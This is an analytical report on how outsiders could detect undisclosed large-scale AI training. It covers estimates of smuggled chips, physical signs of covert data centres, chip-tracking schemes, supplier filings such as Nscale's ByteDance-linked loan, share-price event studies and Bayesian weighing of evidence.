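Smuggled chips are relevant to detecting undisclosed AI development because someone has already tried to hide where they are. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

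Epoch reached this figure by two routes. The first follows diversion, the point at which chips leave legitimate sales channels. Epoch listed the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for allegations that might be false and for smuggling that nobody had found. A simplified version of the calculation is

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

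Epoch's central values for the two shares are 80 per cent and about 25 per cent, which would give about 900,000. Its median for this route is lower, about 530,000, because it also discounts individual cases in which the chips may never have reached China.

The answer depends heavily on the 25 per cent figure, which nobody has measured. Epoch based it partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. If only 10 per cent of smuggling had come to light, the simplified formula would give about 2.3 million, and at 80 per cent it would give about 280,000. Epoch chose a higher value than people use for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually uncover the earlier shipments as well.

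Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth arrived, although other passages imply that more than half of the $2.5 billion worth did. If either case turned out very differently in court, the estimate would change substantially.

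The second route starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then raised the total to allow for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This route gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

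The two estimates roughly agree, which is encouraging. Epoch averaged their simulated results, producing a narrower range than either had alone. That narrowing would be fully justified only if their errors were independent, but both estimates rely on some of the same cases and press reports.

Other researchers have reached similar totals. The table below includes an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, published alongside CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), and one by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk has also tried to count every chip China has obtained by any means, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

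| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its second route on CNAS's method, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates comes from the type of chip. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100.

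Earlier forecasts were too low. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. They simulated the two large-scale smuggling methods they thought most likely and concluded that a determined effort might obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. The simulation results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, and the later estimates for 2024 are towards the top of that range.

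The trade appears to supply many separate buyers, so a total of 660,000 does not mean that a giant secret cluster exists. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. But one or two of the larger orders could supply enough chips for a training run like those that produced the recent Chinese models Unemployment Labs examined.

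### Electricity, cooling and buildings

Hidden chips use electricity and give off heat, so the companies that supply power and cooling can notice a large site. A utility sees a load that stays high and nearly constant day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power when people go home. To estimate how many chips are inside, the utility has to allow for the power used by cooling and other equipment. Epoch estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

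Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A utility would certainly know about a 10 MW customer, but it could not tell from the size of the load whether the customer was running an AI project.

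The cooling equipment is more distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 MW of heat, which requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the site might occupy only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are usually found at much larger buildings. In the US, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of those at or below that size. A supplier asked to provide a row of cooling towers for a small building would have good reason to suspect a data centre, and the towers would stand out in a satellite image.

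Builders and planning offices know about a site while it is still going up. Epoch uses permits and company documents along with satellite images to confirm the details of the data centres it has found. These sources are best for big commercial projects, which attract publicity and involve more workers and paperwork than small sites.

The satellite evidence comes mainly from one study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a classifier that looked for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen, so the test does not prove that small sites are undetectable. The sample of large sites was also small, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the classifier would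 find every large site. Intelligence agencies may have better images and methods than those published.

The physical evidence weakens quickly as a site shrinks. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's power figures and the same 35 per cent utilisation as before. The last column shows how many data centres worldwide are above each size, based on figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

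| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Typical cooling | Data centres above this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 33 days | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 11 months | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

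A search for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to examine perhaps a thousand data centres, as well as factories and other sites that might raise false alarms. Pilz and Heim put the number of data centres at 335 to 1,325, with only 70 per cent confidence. They thought this range was probably too low because they lacked data on Chinese sites and on data centres that companies run for themselves. Three years of rapid construction must have raised the number further.

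At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a supermarket or a mid-sized office. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are of a kind found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings. Millions of ordinary US businesses could draw a similar amount of power.

The time column shows that even a site with 100 H100-equivalents could pass the strictest of the proposed treaty limits, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in under a year. Enforcing the strictest limits therefore requires inspectors to find small sites, which physical searches are worst at finding. The loosest limit, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, would be much easier to police in this respect.

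Combining detection methods reduces the number of hidden sites missed. If satellites found 80 per cent of them and utility records independently found 50 per cent, the two together would miss only 10 per cent. However, an owner who deliberately hides a site may weaken several kinds of evidence at once, so the misses would no longer be independent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

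Other physical signs are better for confirming a suspicion than for starting a search. For instance, sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, but only if someone places the sensors near the suspected site. Internet traffic is weak evidence because the heavy exchange of data during training happens inside the cluster.

### Tracking chips instead of finding sites

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should rely mainly on tracking chips, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Covert data centres may be hard to find, and better distributed training methods may allow many separate sites to work as one. They would still monitor data centres, but expect that to be less reliable.

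Inspectors could start by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Future chips could also show roughly where they are by replying to signals from servers around the world. The reply time would limit how far away a chip could be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. However, each chip would be identified by a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

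Governments would not have to inspect every chip. Fist and Grunewald's 2023 paper proposed a register of exported chips and random checks on whether owners still had them. If *N* chips are missing from a register of *S*, each check has a probability of *N*/*S* of picking a missing one. The number of checks needed to find at least one with probability *p* is

ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

If 10,000 of a million registered chips were missing, 229 random checks would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year, which is very few for what they would reveal. The method can take even fewer checks when applied to a single suspicious owner. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, five random checks would have had about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

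But random checks can find only chips that have gone missing from the register, and no such register existed when Fist and Grunewald wrote. Millions of chips are already in use, and some have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if new chips were tracked perfectly, governments would need to search for hidden sites only once, when a treaty began. That search would still have all the difficulties described above.

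A 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is that a secret project could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute if countries had agreed to restrict AI development. With a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that is about 20,000 to 280,000, well below Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of a million. Their limit is the largest amount that cannot be ruled out from the records, while the AI Futures Project tried to judge what a secret project could realistically get.

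The group expects such a project to progress slowly because it would have far less compute than an open one, but slow progress could still be dangerous. At 35 per cent utilisation, 20,000 H100-equivalents working together would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five and a half months, and 280,000 would do it in 12 days. Even 20,000 in a single building would draw about 20 MW, enough to give satellites a good chance of finding it. Spreading the same chips over many small sites would make them much harder to find, but also harder to use for one large training run.

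If no new chips could reach a secret project, its existing chips would gradually wear out. Epoch puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. But better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Unless a treaty also slowed research into those methods, an ageing secret cluster could train more capable models each year for as long as most of its chips kept working.

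## What company filings, loan agreements and share prices show

An observer can look for undisclosed AI development in suppliers' financial disclosures, as well as through chip counts and physical searches. A supplier that borrows or sells shares has to tell lenders and investors where its income comes from, and some of that information becomes public. In 2026, for example, a British company's share-offering documents showed that a Chinese firm had been using advanced Nvidia chips in Norway.

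### The Nscale loan

Nscale is a London company that rents out AI chips. On 18 September 2026 it filed a prospectus, which describes a business to possible shareholders, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to CNA's *Nvidia-backed AI cloud firm Nscale reveals revenue surge in US IPO filing*, one customer, which Nscale did not name in the prospectus, provided 52 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year.

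A supporting loan agreement contained a more useful name, that of a Singapore company called Spring. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes the $105 million agreement, which the parties signed on 12 June 2025 and restated on 22 September 2025. The loan, which Macquarie Bank administered as agent, financed 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Nscale's data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement mentioned a cloud contract with Spring, but neither it nor the prospectus mentioned ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. On 23 September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Spring was a ByteDance subsidiary and had brought in nearly three-quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales.

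The *Financial Times* also reported that the arrangement was legal, because US export rules at the time did not stop a Chinese company from renting these chips abroad.

Macquarie nevertheless saw a risk, and made Nscale monitor how Spring used the chips and report any "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might break US export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*. Nscale also had an outside firm investigate Spring and ByteDance. A private lender had imposed something close to the customer checks that Heim and colleagues wanted governments to require of cloud providers. But any reports would go to the bank and concern export violations. A large training run was lawful, so Nscale might have had no reason to report one.

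Outsiders now knew the customer, the site, the number of chips and the date of the loan, so they could roughly estimate the cluster's computing power. If a B200 does two and a half times the work of an H100, as assumed earlier for Blackwell chips, the cluster was equivalent to 5,760 H100s. At 35 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 57 days. It was similar in size to the larger clusters used for the recent Chinese models that Unemployment Labs examined.

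The revenue gives a second estimate, of how much computing Spring actually bought. Tom's Hardware puts Spring's payments at $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in 2025. Nscale's price per chip is not public, but a Japanese operator, Datasection, disclosed in a 2025 filing that it charged about $3.09 an hour for a B200 on a three-year contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. At that price,

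$24 million ÷ $3.09 = 7.8 million chip-hours,

or all 2,304 chips for about 140 days. At the same utilisation as before, that comes to 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Spring could therefore have trained a model above the EU's threshold if it had spent about half of that time on a single run, but the revenue figures cannot show whether it did.

At Datasection's price, the Glomfjord chips would have earned only about $31 million in six months, but the unnamed customer accounted for about $73 million, or 52 per cent, of Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026. Either Nscale had a new largest customer, or ByteDance was renting far more than the loan agreement showed, or the price was much higher than Datasection's.

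On 1 December, the *Financial Times* reported more deals, based on internal documents and people familiar with them. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*, which relays the report, ByteDance was also using an Nscale data centre in Iceland. The Chinese internet company Tencent had agreed to lease about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at a site in Indonesia that Nscale expected to finish in early 2027. In total, Nscale had promised Chinese customers at least 30 MW, worth around $3 billion. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its article *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA*. If the report is right, the public filings showed only a small part of Nscale's Chinese business.

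The relationship had also been reported before the filings. In April 2025, nearly 17 months before the prospectus, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) described an offering document in which Nscale sought about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance. Data Center Dynamics picked up the story. The loan agreement added proof that Nscale had signed a contract with Spring, along with the number of chips and their location. The contract was much smaller than the plan, and smaller than ByteDance's arrangements elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports a planned cluster almost 16 times the size of the one in Norway, to which Nvidia had no objection.

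Loan documents are a promising place to look because lenders want to know who will be paying the borrower. Lider's *Milijarde teku u podatkovne centre, ali TikTok i Telegram kvare posao*, a Croatian article based on *Financial Times* reporting, gives another Norwegian example. Some investors walked away from data centres run by a company called Green Mountain because ByteDance or TikTok was a tenant. In 2024, ByteDance asked that no American banks or investors take part in Green Mountain's financing, which a Macquarie company eventually led. ByteDance says it works with financial institutions worldwide, including American ones. A customer with such influence can affect which lenders, in which countries, learn about its plans.

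### Large customers without names

Suppliers often announce a big contract without naming the customer, since US reporting rules let them give a large customer's share of revenue without its name. Fortune (2025) found that, in one filing, the American cloud company CoreWeave named Microsoft as the source of 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue but did not identify the source of another 15 per cent.

SpaceX, which now rents out AI computers as well as launching rockets, identifies customers by letter in its accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Customer A provided 16.6 per cent of revenue and Customer B 34.5 per cent. Business Today cites a Bloomberg report in which a person familiar with the matter identified Customer B as Anthropic. The percentages are shares of the whole company's revenue, so Customer A's figure doesn't show whether it was renting computers or buying something else.

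Anthropic, SpaceX's customer, disclosed in its own filings much of what SpaceX had left out. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compared what the two companies had told investors. In June, SpaceX described payments from Anthropic of $1.25 billion a month. In October, Anthropic's filing for its own share offering put the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the promised capacity. Only Anthropic had filed the new terms, so someone who followed SpaceX alone would have missed that the commitment had more than doubled. A developer that stays private does not file share-offering documents.

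The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) reports that SpaceX's chief financial officer told a conference on 10 September 2026 about a newer hosting deal, worth $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, but did not name the customer. An observer could try to estimate the number of chips from SpaceX's published contract with Google. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Lands Multi-Year Google Cloud Deal* puts that contract at $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, or about $8,400 per chip. At that rate, $1.11 billion would pay for about 133,000 chips. At Datasection's hourly price, equivalent to about $2,260 a month per chip, it would pay for about 490,000. So even an exact dollar figure leaves the size of the cluster uncertain by a factor of almost four unless the observer knows the type of chip and what else the price includes.

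The Google contract also shows that a lot can remain unknown after a supplier names its customer. The public knows the price, the number of chips and the dates (October 2026 to June 2029), but can't tell from them which models Google will train or run.

In February 2026, Akamai, an American internet company, disclosed a four-year, $200 million contract with "a major U.S. tech company" for a cluster of several thousand Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chips. These chips lack the fast direct links that Nvidia builds into its main training products, so they are better suited to running finished models and to smaller training jobs. The contract comes to about $5,700 an hour, which would cover 3,800 chips at an assumed $1.50 per chip per hour, or fewer if other services make up much of the price. The cluster looks like an unlikely site for a leading training run, though the customer could still use it to test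 or run an undisclosed model.

The case of Broadcom, which helps other companies design and build AI chips, shows the risk of guessing who an unnamed customer is. On 4 September 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion worth of AI equipment. Analysts and journalists quickly guessed that the customer was OpenAI. The guess was reasonable, because the *Financial Times* had just reported that OpenAI planned to produce its own chip with Broadcom.

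On 13 October, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a very large chip project. But Charlie Kawwas, a senior Broadcom executive, said on television that day that OpenAI was not the unnamed customer that had placed a $10 billion order with Broadcom. On 11 December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the customer was Anthropic, which had ordered systems built around Google's chips and had since ordered another $11 billion worth.

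For more than five weeks, many well-informed people wrongly attributed a real order to OpenAI, though they were right that it was working with Broadcom. Broadcom named the actual customer almost two months after that. A hidden project could benefit from the same mistake, because outsiders who already know of a plausible customer have little reason to look for another.

| Supplier's disclosure | What it fixed | What it left open | How a name emerged |
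|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale's 2026 filings | 2,304 B200s in Glomfjord, a $105 million loan, 2025 dates | What the chips did | The loan agreement named Spring, and the *Financial Times* linked it to ByteDance |
| SpaceX's Customer B, third quarter of 2026 | 34.5 per cent of revenue | Name, number of chips, purpose | Bloomberg's source identified Anthropic |
| SpaceX's new customer, September 2026 | $1.11 billion a month from 1 December | Name, number of chips, purpose | SpaceX withheld it at the announcement |
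| Akamai's cluster, February 2026 | $200 million over four years, type of chip, "multi-thousand" size | Name, exact number, purpose | Akamai withheld it at the announcement |
| Broadcom's customer, September 2025 | More than $10 billion of AI equipment | Name, site, purpose | Analysts guessed OpenAI, then Broadcom named Anthropic |

A supplier may also publish only a total for all its customers. Between June and August 2026, the cloud company Oracle received $11.4 billion in customer prepayments. Tom's Hardware notes that Tencent had reportedly leased about 100,000 chips from Oracle for $7 billion, with about 30 per cent payable in advance. That deposit would be about $2.1 billion, less than a fifth of Oracle's total, and the accounts do not show whether the total includes it.

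Even a supplier's internal records may not show what a customer was doing. The cloud provider Megaspeed, whose missing chips were discussed earlier, recorded large transactions with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* lists a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million a system, so the machines were probably similar. If each was a rack of 72 chips, a common Blackwell arrangement, and the two entries don't overlap, Apex had arranged access to about 76,000 chips. But the records don't identify the end users, and they don't show that any hardware went to China or whether anyone there used the machines remotely. The US government blacklisted both Apex and Megaspeed in November 2026, and Alibaba disputes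 Apex's listing.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

Share prices might fill some of these gaps, because investors with better information may buy a supplier's shares before the public knows why. After Tan announced the $10 billion order, Broadcom's shares rose about 9 per cent in a day. The rise showed that investors thought the order was valuable, but it did not help identify Anthropic as the customer.

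The most famous attempt to learn a secret from share prices dates from 1954. Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wanted to know which material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. His colleagues who knew were not allowed to tell him. He used public sources to find companies that produced the possible materials, which included lithium, beryllium and thorium, and compared their share prices. The shares of the Lithium Corporation of America stood out. Alchian correctly concluded that the material was lithium and wrote a memo for his colleagues, but officials had it confiscated and destroyed.

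In *The Stock Market Speaks*, Joseph Newhard (2014) reconstructed the analysis from historical prices, concentrating on the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954. The test was the first in a series that introduced lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen, as a bomb fuel. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48 per cent within three weeks of the test, then fell back to finish March up 28 per cent, well ahead of the other companies he examined and of the Dow Jones index. Over all of 1954 they returned 461 per cent. In this method, now called an event study, the analyst picks the date of an important event and checks whether a share price moved more than the market can explain.

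Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because Newhard knew the right answer and the date of the test before he began. Nobody can now check Alchian's memo to see how many companies he considered, what period he used or how confident he was. Alchian later recalled that the shares went from $2 or $3 to about $13 between August and December and that he wrote the memo in January, before the bomb test. This conflicts with Newhard's account, in which the key rise follows a test in March. The roughly fivefold rise Alchian remembered is closer to the return for the whole of 1954, so he may have compressed the dates.

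The annual figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A return of 461 per cent means that the shares ended the year worth 5.6 times their starting value. They gained 28 per cent in March, so they rose more than fourfold over the other eleven months. Some of this may have reflected military demand, but lithium also had growing civilian uses, for instance in greases and ceramics, and American shares in general did very well in 1954, with the Dow rising 44 per cent.

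It also matters how many companies the observer watches. Suppose that a small mining company's shares have a 5 per cent chance of jumping by 28 per cent or more in any month for unrelated reasons. If an observer follows six such companies, and their prices move independently, the chance that at least one of them will jump is

1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup> = 0.26.

Even a list as short as Alchian's would therefore carry about a one in four chance of a misleading signal. An observer of 300 AI suppliers with similarly volatile shares would expect 15 such jumps every month. Alchian could keep his list short because physics limited the possible fuels. A list can also leave out the right answer. The large American hydrogen device of 1952 used liquid deuterium, so an observer who had compared only metal producers before that test could not have identified the fuel.

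Alchian still identified lithium correctly without access to secrets, and the rise in March was large. But he already knew that the United States was building a hydrogen bomb, and he only had to choose among a few possible fuels. Someone looking for undisclosed AI development usually has to establish that the project exists, and one would expect chip sales to rise either way.

A project must also be large relative to its supplier to noticeably affect the share price. Lithium Corporation was a small company with a narrow range of products. A cluster of 10,000 B200s would cost about $544 million at the price Datasection paid in 2025 ($54,400 per chip, including servers), but that is less than 0.3 per cent of annual sales for a supplier that sells $200 billion a year. Spring's contract was large enough to matter to Nscale, but Nscale had no publicly traded shares in 2025.

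### How slowly prices take in news

In *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (2008), Lauren Cohen and Andrea Frazzini found that investors can be slow to act on business relationships that companies have already disclosed. American companies had to report customers that accounted for at least 10 per cent of their sales, and Cohen and Frazzini used these reports to match suppliers with their main customers between 1980 and 2004. Each month, they ranked the suppliers by their customers' share returns in the previous month. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the suppliers whose customers had done best and betting against those whose customers had done worst.

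This strategy earned more than 1.5 per cent a month, or over 18 per cent a year. If share prices had reflected the customers' news at once, it would have earned only the normal reward for its risk. One example is Coastcast, which made golf club heads and sold about half its output to Callaway. When Callaway warned of poor sales in June 2001, Callaway's shares fell about 30 per cent in two days, but Coastcast's hardly moved at first and declined over the next two months. Investors could have learned from Coastcast's filings that the warning came from its biggest customer.

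Cohen and Frazzini attribute the delay to limited attention, since investors can't follow every company connected to the ones they own. They support this explanation with their finding that the delay was shorter when more investment funds held shares in both the supplier and the customer. The pattern may be weaker today because traders have known about it since 2008 and have had reason to trade on it. It may also be weaker for AI companies, which receive far more attention than most companies.

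If share prices react slowly even to links disclosed in public filings, an unchanged price is poor evidence that nothing has happened. An observer who reads the filings may notice a connection before most investors do, but only if the supplier names the customer. Cohen and Frazzini had to omit customers they could not identify from their list of linked companies, and those customers are the ones of most interest for detecting hidden AI projects.

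They also mostly study how public news about a customer affects its supplier's share price, which is the opposite direction from Alchian's study. Detecting a secret project requires inferring private news about the customer from the supplier, which is harder.

### Telling risky development from ordinary growth

An expanding industry would produce nearly all the evidence in these cases even without undisclosed AI development. Companies rent more chips, their suppliers borrow to buy them, and share prices rise. An observer would need evidence that ordinary growth does not explain.

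In Alchian's case, the fuel for the bomb came from a short list of unusual materials. AI has no obvious equivalent, something that a developer needs for dangerous work and for little else. The B200s in Glomfjord could be used to train a model with dangerous abilities or to recommend videos. Large, well-connected clusters are a somewhat more specific sign because fewer activities require them, but every leading developer now wants them for its normal products.

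A gap between a developer's spending and the cost of its known activities would be better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several suppliers' filings show that a developer is renting $14 billion worth of computing a year. Its public services appear to need $8 billion worth, and its announced research might take another $2 billion. The remaining $4 billion would be unexplained, and it would be more suspicious if it continued for years without a new product. But each of these figures is an estimate, and if the public services actually needed $12 billion worth, the gap would disappear.

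Evidence of that kind can show that a project is unexplained, but not that it is risky. Evidence of risk would probably require a supplier to act on something it knew about the work itself. If Nscale had reported suspicious use to Macquarie, and the bank had then demanded its money back while continuing to lend to similar data centres, an outsider could reasonably infer that something was wrong with Spring's use. Even then, the most likely explanation would be an export violation, because the loan required Nscale to look for those.

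Lenders' recent behaviour does not pass this test. In November 2026, new US rules gave data centres that already provided substantial computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that banks then delayed or reconsidered several loans, including one of $6.6 billion for a company whose Malaysian data centres serve ByteDance. The banks were reacting to a legal risk that affected all such borrowers, so they would have done the same whatever ByteDance was training.

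Financial records would be more useful if developers had to register every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, wherever it took place, because a regulator could then compare the register with suppliers' filings. Spring's estimated 7.8 million chip-hours would be enough for such a run. If the register contained nothing from ByteDance, the regulator would have good reason to ask Nscale for its usage records, which could show whether the chips had been used together for one large job.

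## How far one observation should change an observer's belief

Suppose a regulator wonders whether a company is secretly training an AI model at one of its sites. The local utility then applies to upgrade the power line that serves the site. The regulator can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how much this application should change their belief.

The regulator needs three numbers. The prior is the probability of a hidden project before the news arrives. The detection rate is the probability that the application appears if there is a hidden project, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it appears if there isn't one. This example uses invented figures of 1 per cent for the prior, 80 per cent for the detection rate and 5 per cent for the false-alarm rate.

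The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

odds after the trace = odds before the trace × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here it is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 16 to 99. That is a probability of 16 ÷ (16 + 99), or about 14 per cent.

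Seeing an application raises the probability of a hidden project from 1 per cent to only about 14 per cent, because innocent sites greatly outnumber sites with hidden projects. Among 10,000 sites like this one, 100 would have a hidden project, and 80 per cent of those, or 80 sites, would produce an application. Of the 9,900 innocent sites, 5 per cent, or 495, would also produce one. A regulator who sees an application is therefore looking at one of 575 sites, of which 80 have a hidden project.

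### False alarms in a large search

The problem gets worse when an observer checks many sites at once, such as Koopmanschap and Barten's 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. If none of them hosted a hidden project, a method with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would still flag about 17 to 66. If exactly one did, each flagged site would have a 1 to 5 per cent chance of being that one.

A weak suspicion can still be useful if a better check can follow it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends using cheap methods to pick out suspect locations and expensive ones to confirm or rule out each suspicion. Among the 10,000 imaginary sites, inspectors would visit 575 and, if their inspections never failed, find 80 of the 100 projects with about 6 per cent of the visits needed to inspect every site.

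Whether a 14 per cent probability is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a real project would be 20 times as bad as inspecting an innocent site, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real project exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. A public accusation should require a much higher probability, because a mistaken accusation does far more harm than a mistaken inspection.

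### When a second trace helps

Suppose a firm that tests AI models now advertises for specialists in a type of model the company has never announced. Assume that this trace has the same two rates as the first, and that the two traces are independent, meaning that, whether or not there is a project, the power-line application makes the advertisement no more or less likely. The regulator can then multiply the odds by 16 again, which gives 256 to 99, or a probability of about 72 per cent.

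But suppose the second trace is a builder's notice for work on the same power line. The notice would follow the application with or without a hidden project, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 14 per cent.

Many pairs of traces fall between these extremes. If the second trace follows the first 90 per cent of the time when there is a project and 45 per cent of the time when there isn't, its likelihood ratio is 2, and the probability rises to 24 per cent.

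An observer can easily count the same evidence twice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500, but this is not independent support for the range in Koopmanschap and Barten, because both figures come from Pilz and Heim. Similarly, much of the coverage of Nscale's Chinese customers relayed reports from the *Financial Times*, so ten such articles would be little stronger evidence than one.

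Suppliers' actions often share a cause. A company that expands for ordinary reasons will buy chips, order cooling equipment, ask for more electricity and borrow money. An observer who treated these four signs as independent evidence, and multiplied a likelihood ratio of 16 for each, would be almost certain of a hidden project, even though ordinary growth might explain all four.

Some combinations of evidence are more informative than others. Baker and colleagues suggest pairing satellite images and public reports with inspections of suspect sites. An inspection adds more than another photograph would, because the innocent explanations for a large building don't explain suspicious equipment or records inside it.

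Bayesian networks, which set out how uncertain quantities depend on one another, are also a formal way to avoid double counting. Bistline, Blum and colleagues used them to represent uncertainties in *Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, starting from experts' estimates of the country's stocks of materials and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A similar network for an AI company could treat its chip orders, power use and loans as effects of a single expansion.

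### When no trace appears

Silence is evidence too. If the utility never applies to strengthen the line, the likelihood ratio is the probability of silence with a project divided by the probability of silence without one:

(1 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.21

The odds fall from 1:99 to about 0.21:99, and the probability drops from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The absence of a trace is therefore evidence against a project whenever a project would make the trace more likely.

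When the detection rate is low, finding no signs of undisclosed development should barely change an observer's belief. With a detection rate of 10 per cent, it would lower the probability of such development only from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent.

Nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are a real example. Most countries have promised under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they are not diverting nuclear material. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued the bomb while bound by the treaty. The IAEA's original system missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons-related research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea. But the first inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted.

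That is one success in seven, or about 14 per cent. If the false-alarm rate was 5 per cent, a clean report from this system would have lowered an observer's suspicion from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. This low success rate is unsurprising, because the system concentrated on sites that governments had declared and was never meant to find secret ones. For this reason, the IAEA does not certify the absence of undeclared facilities in countries that accept only the original system.

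Since the late 1990s, many countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places. According to Baker, this stronger system has had no known major failure but almost no known tests. The exception is Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspect sites, some of them after tips from other governments, and found unexplained uranium particles at all three. One success in one known case is about twice as likely with a detection rate of 95 per cent as with one of 50 per cent, so it is only weak evidence for the higher rate.

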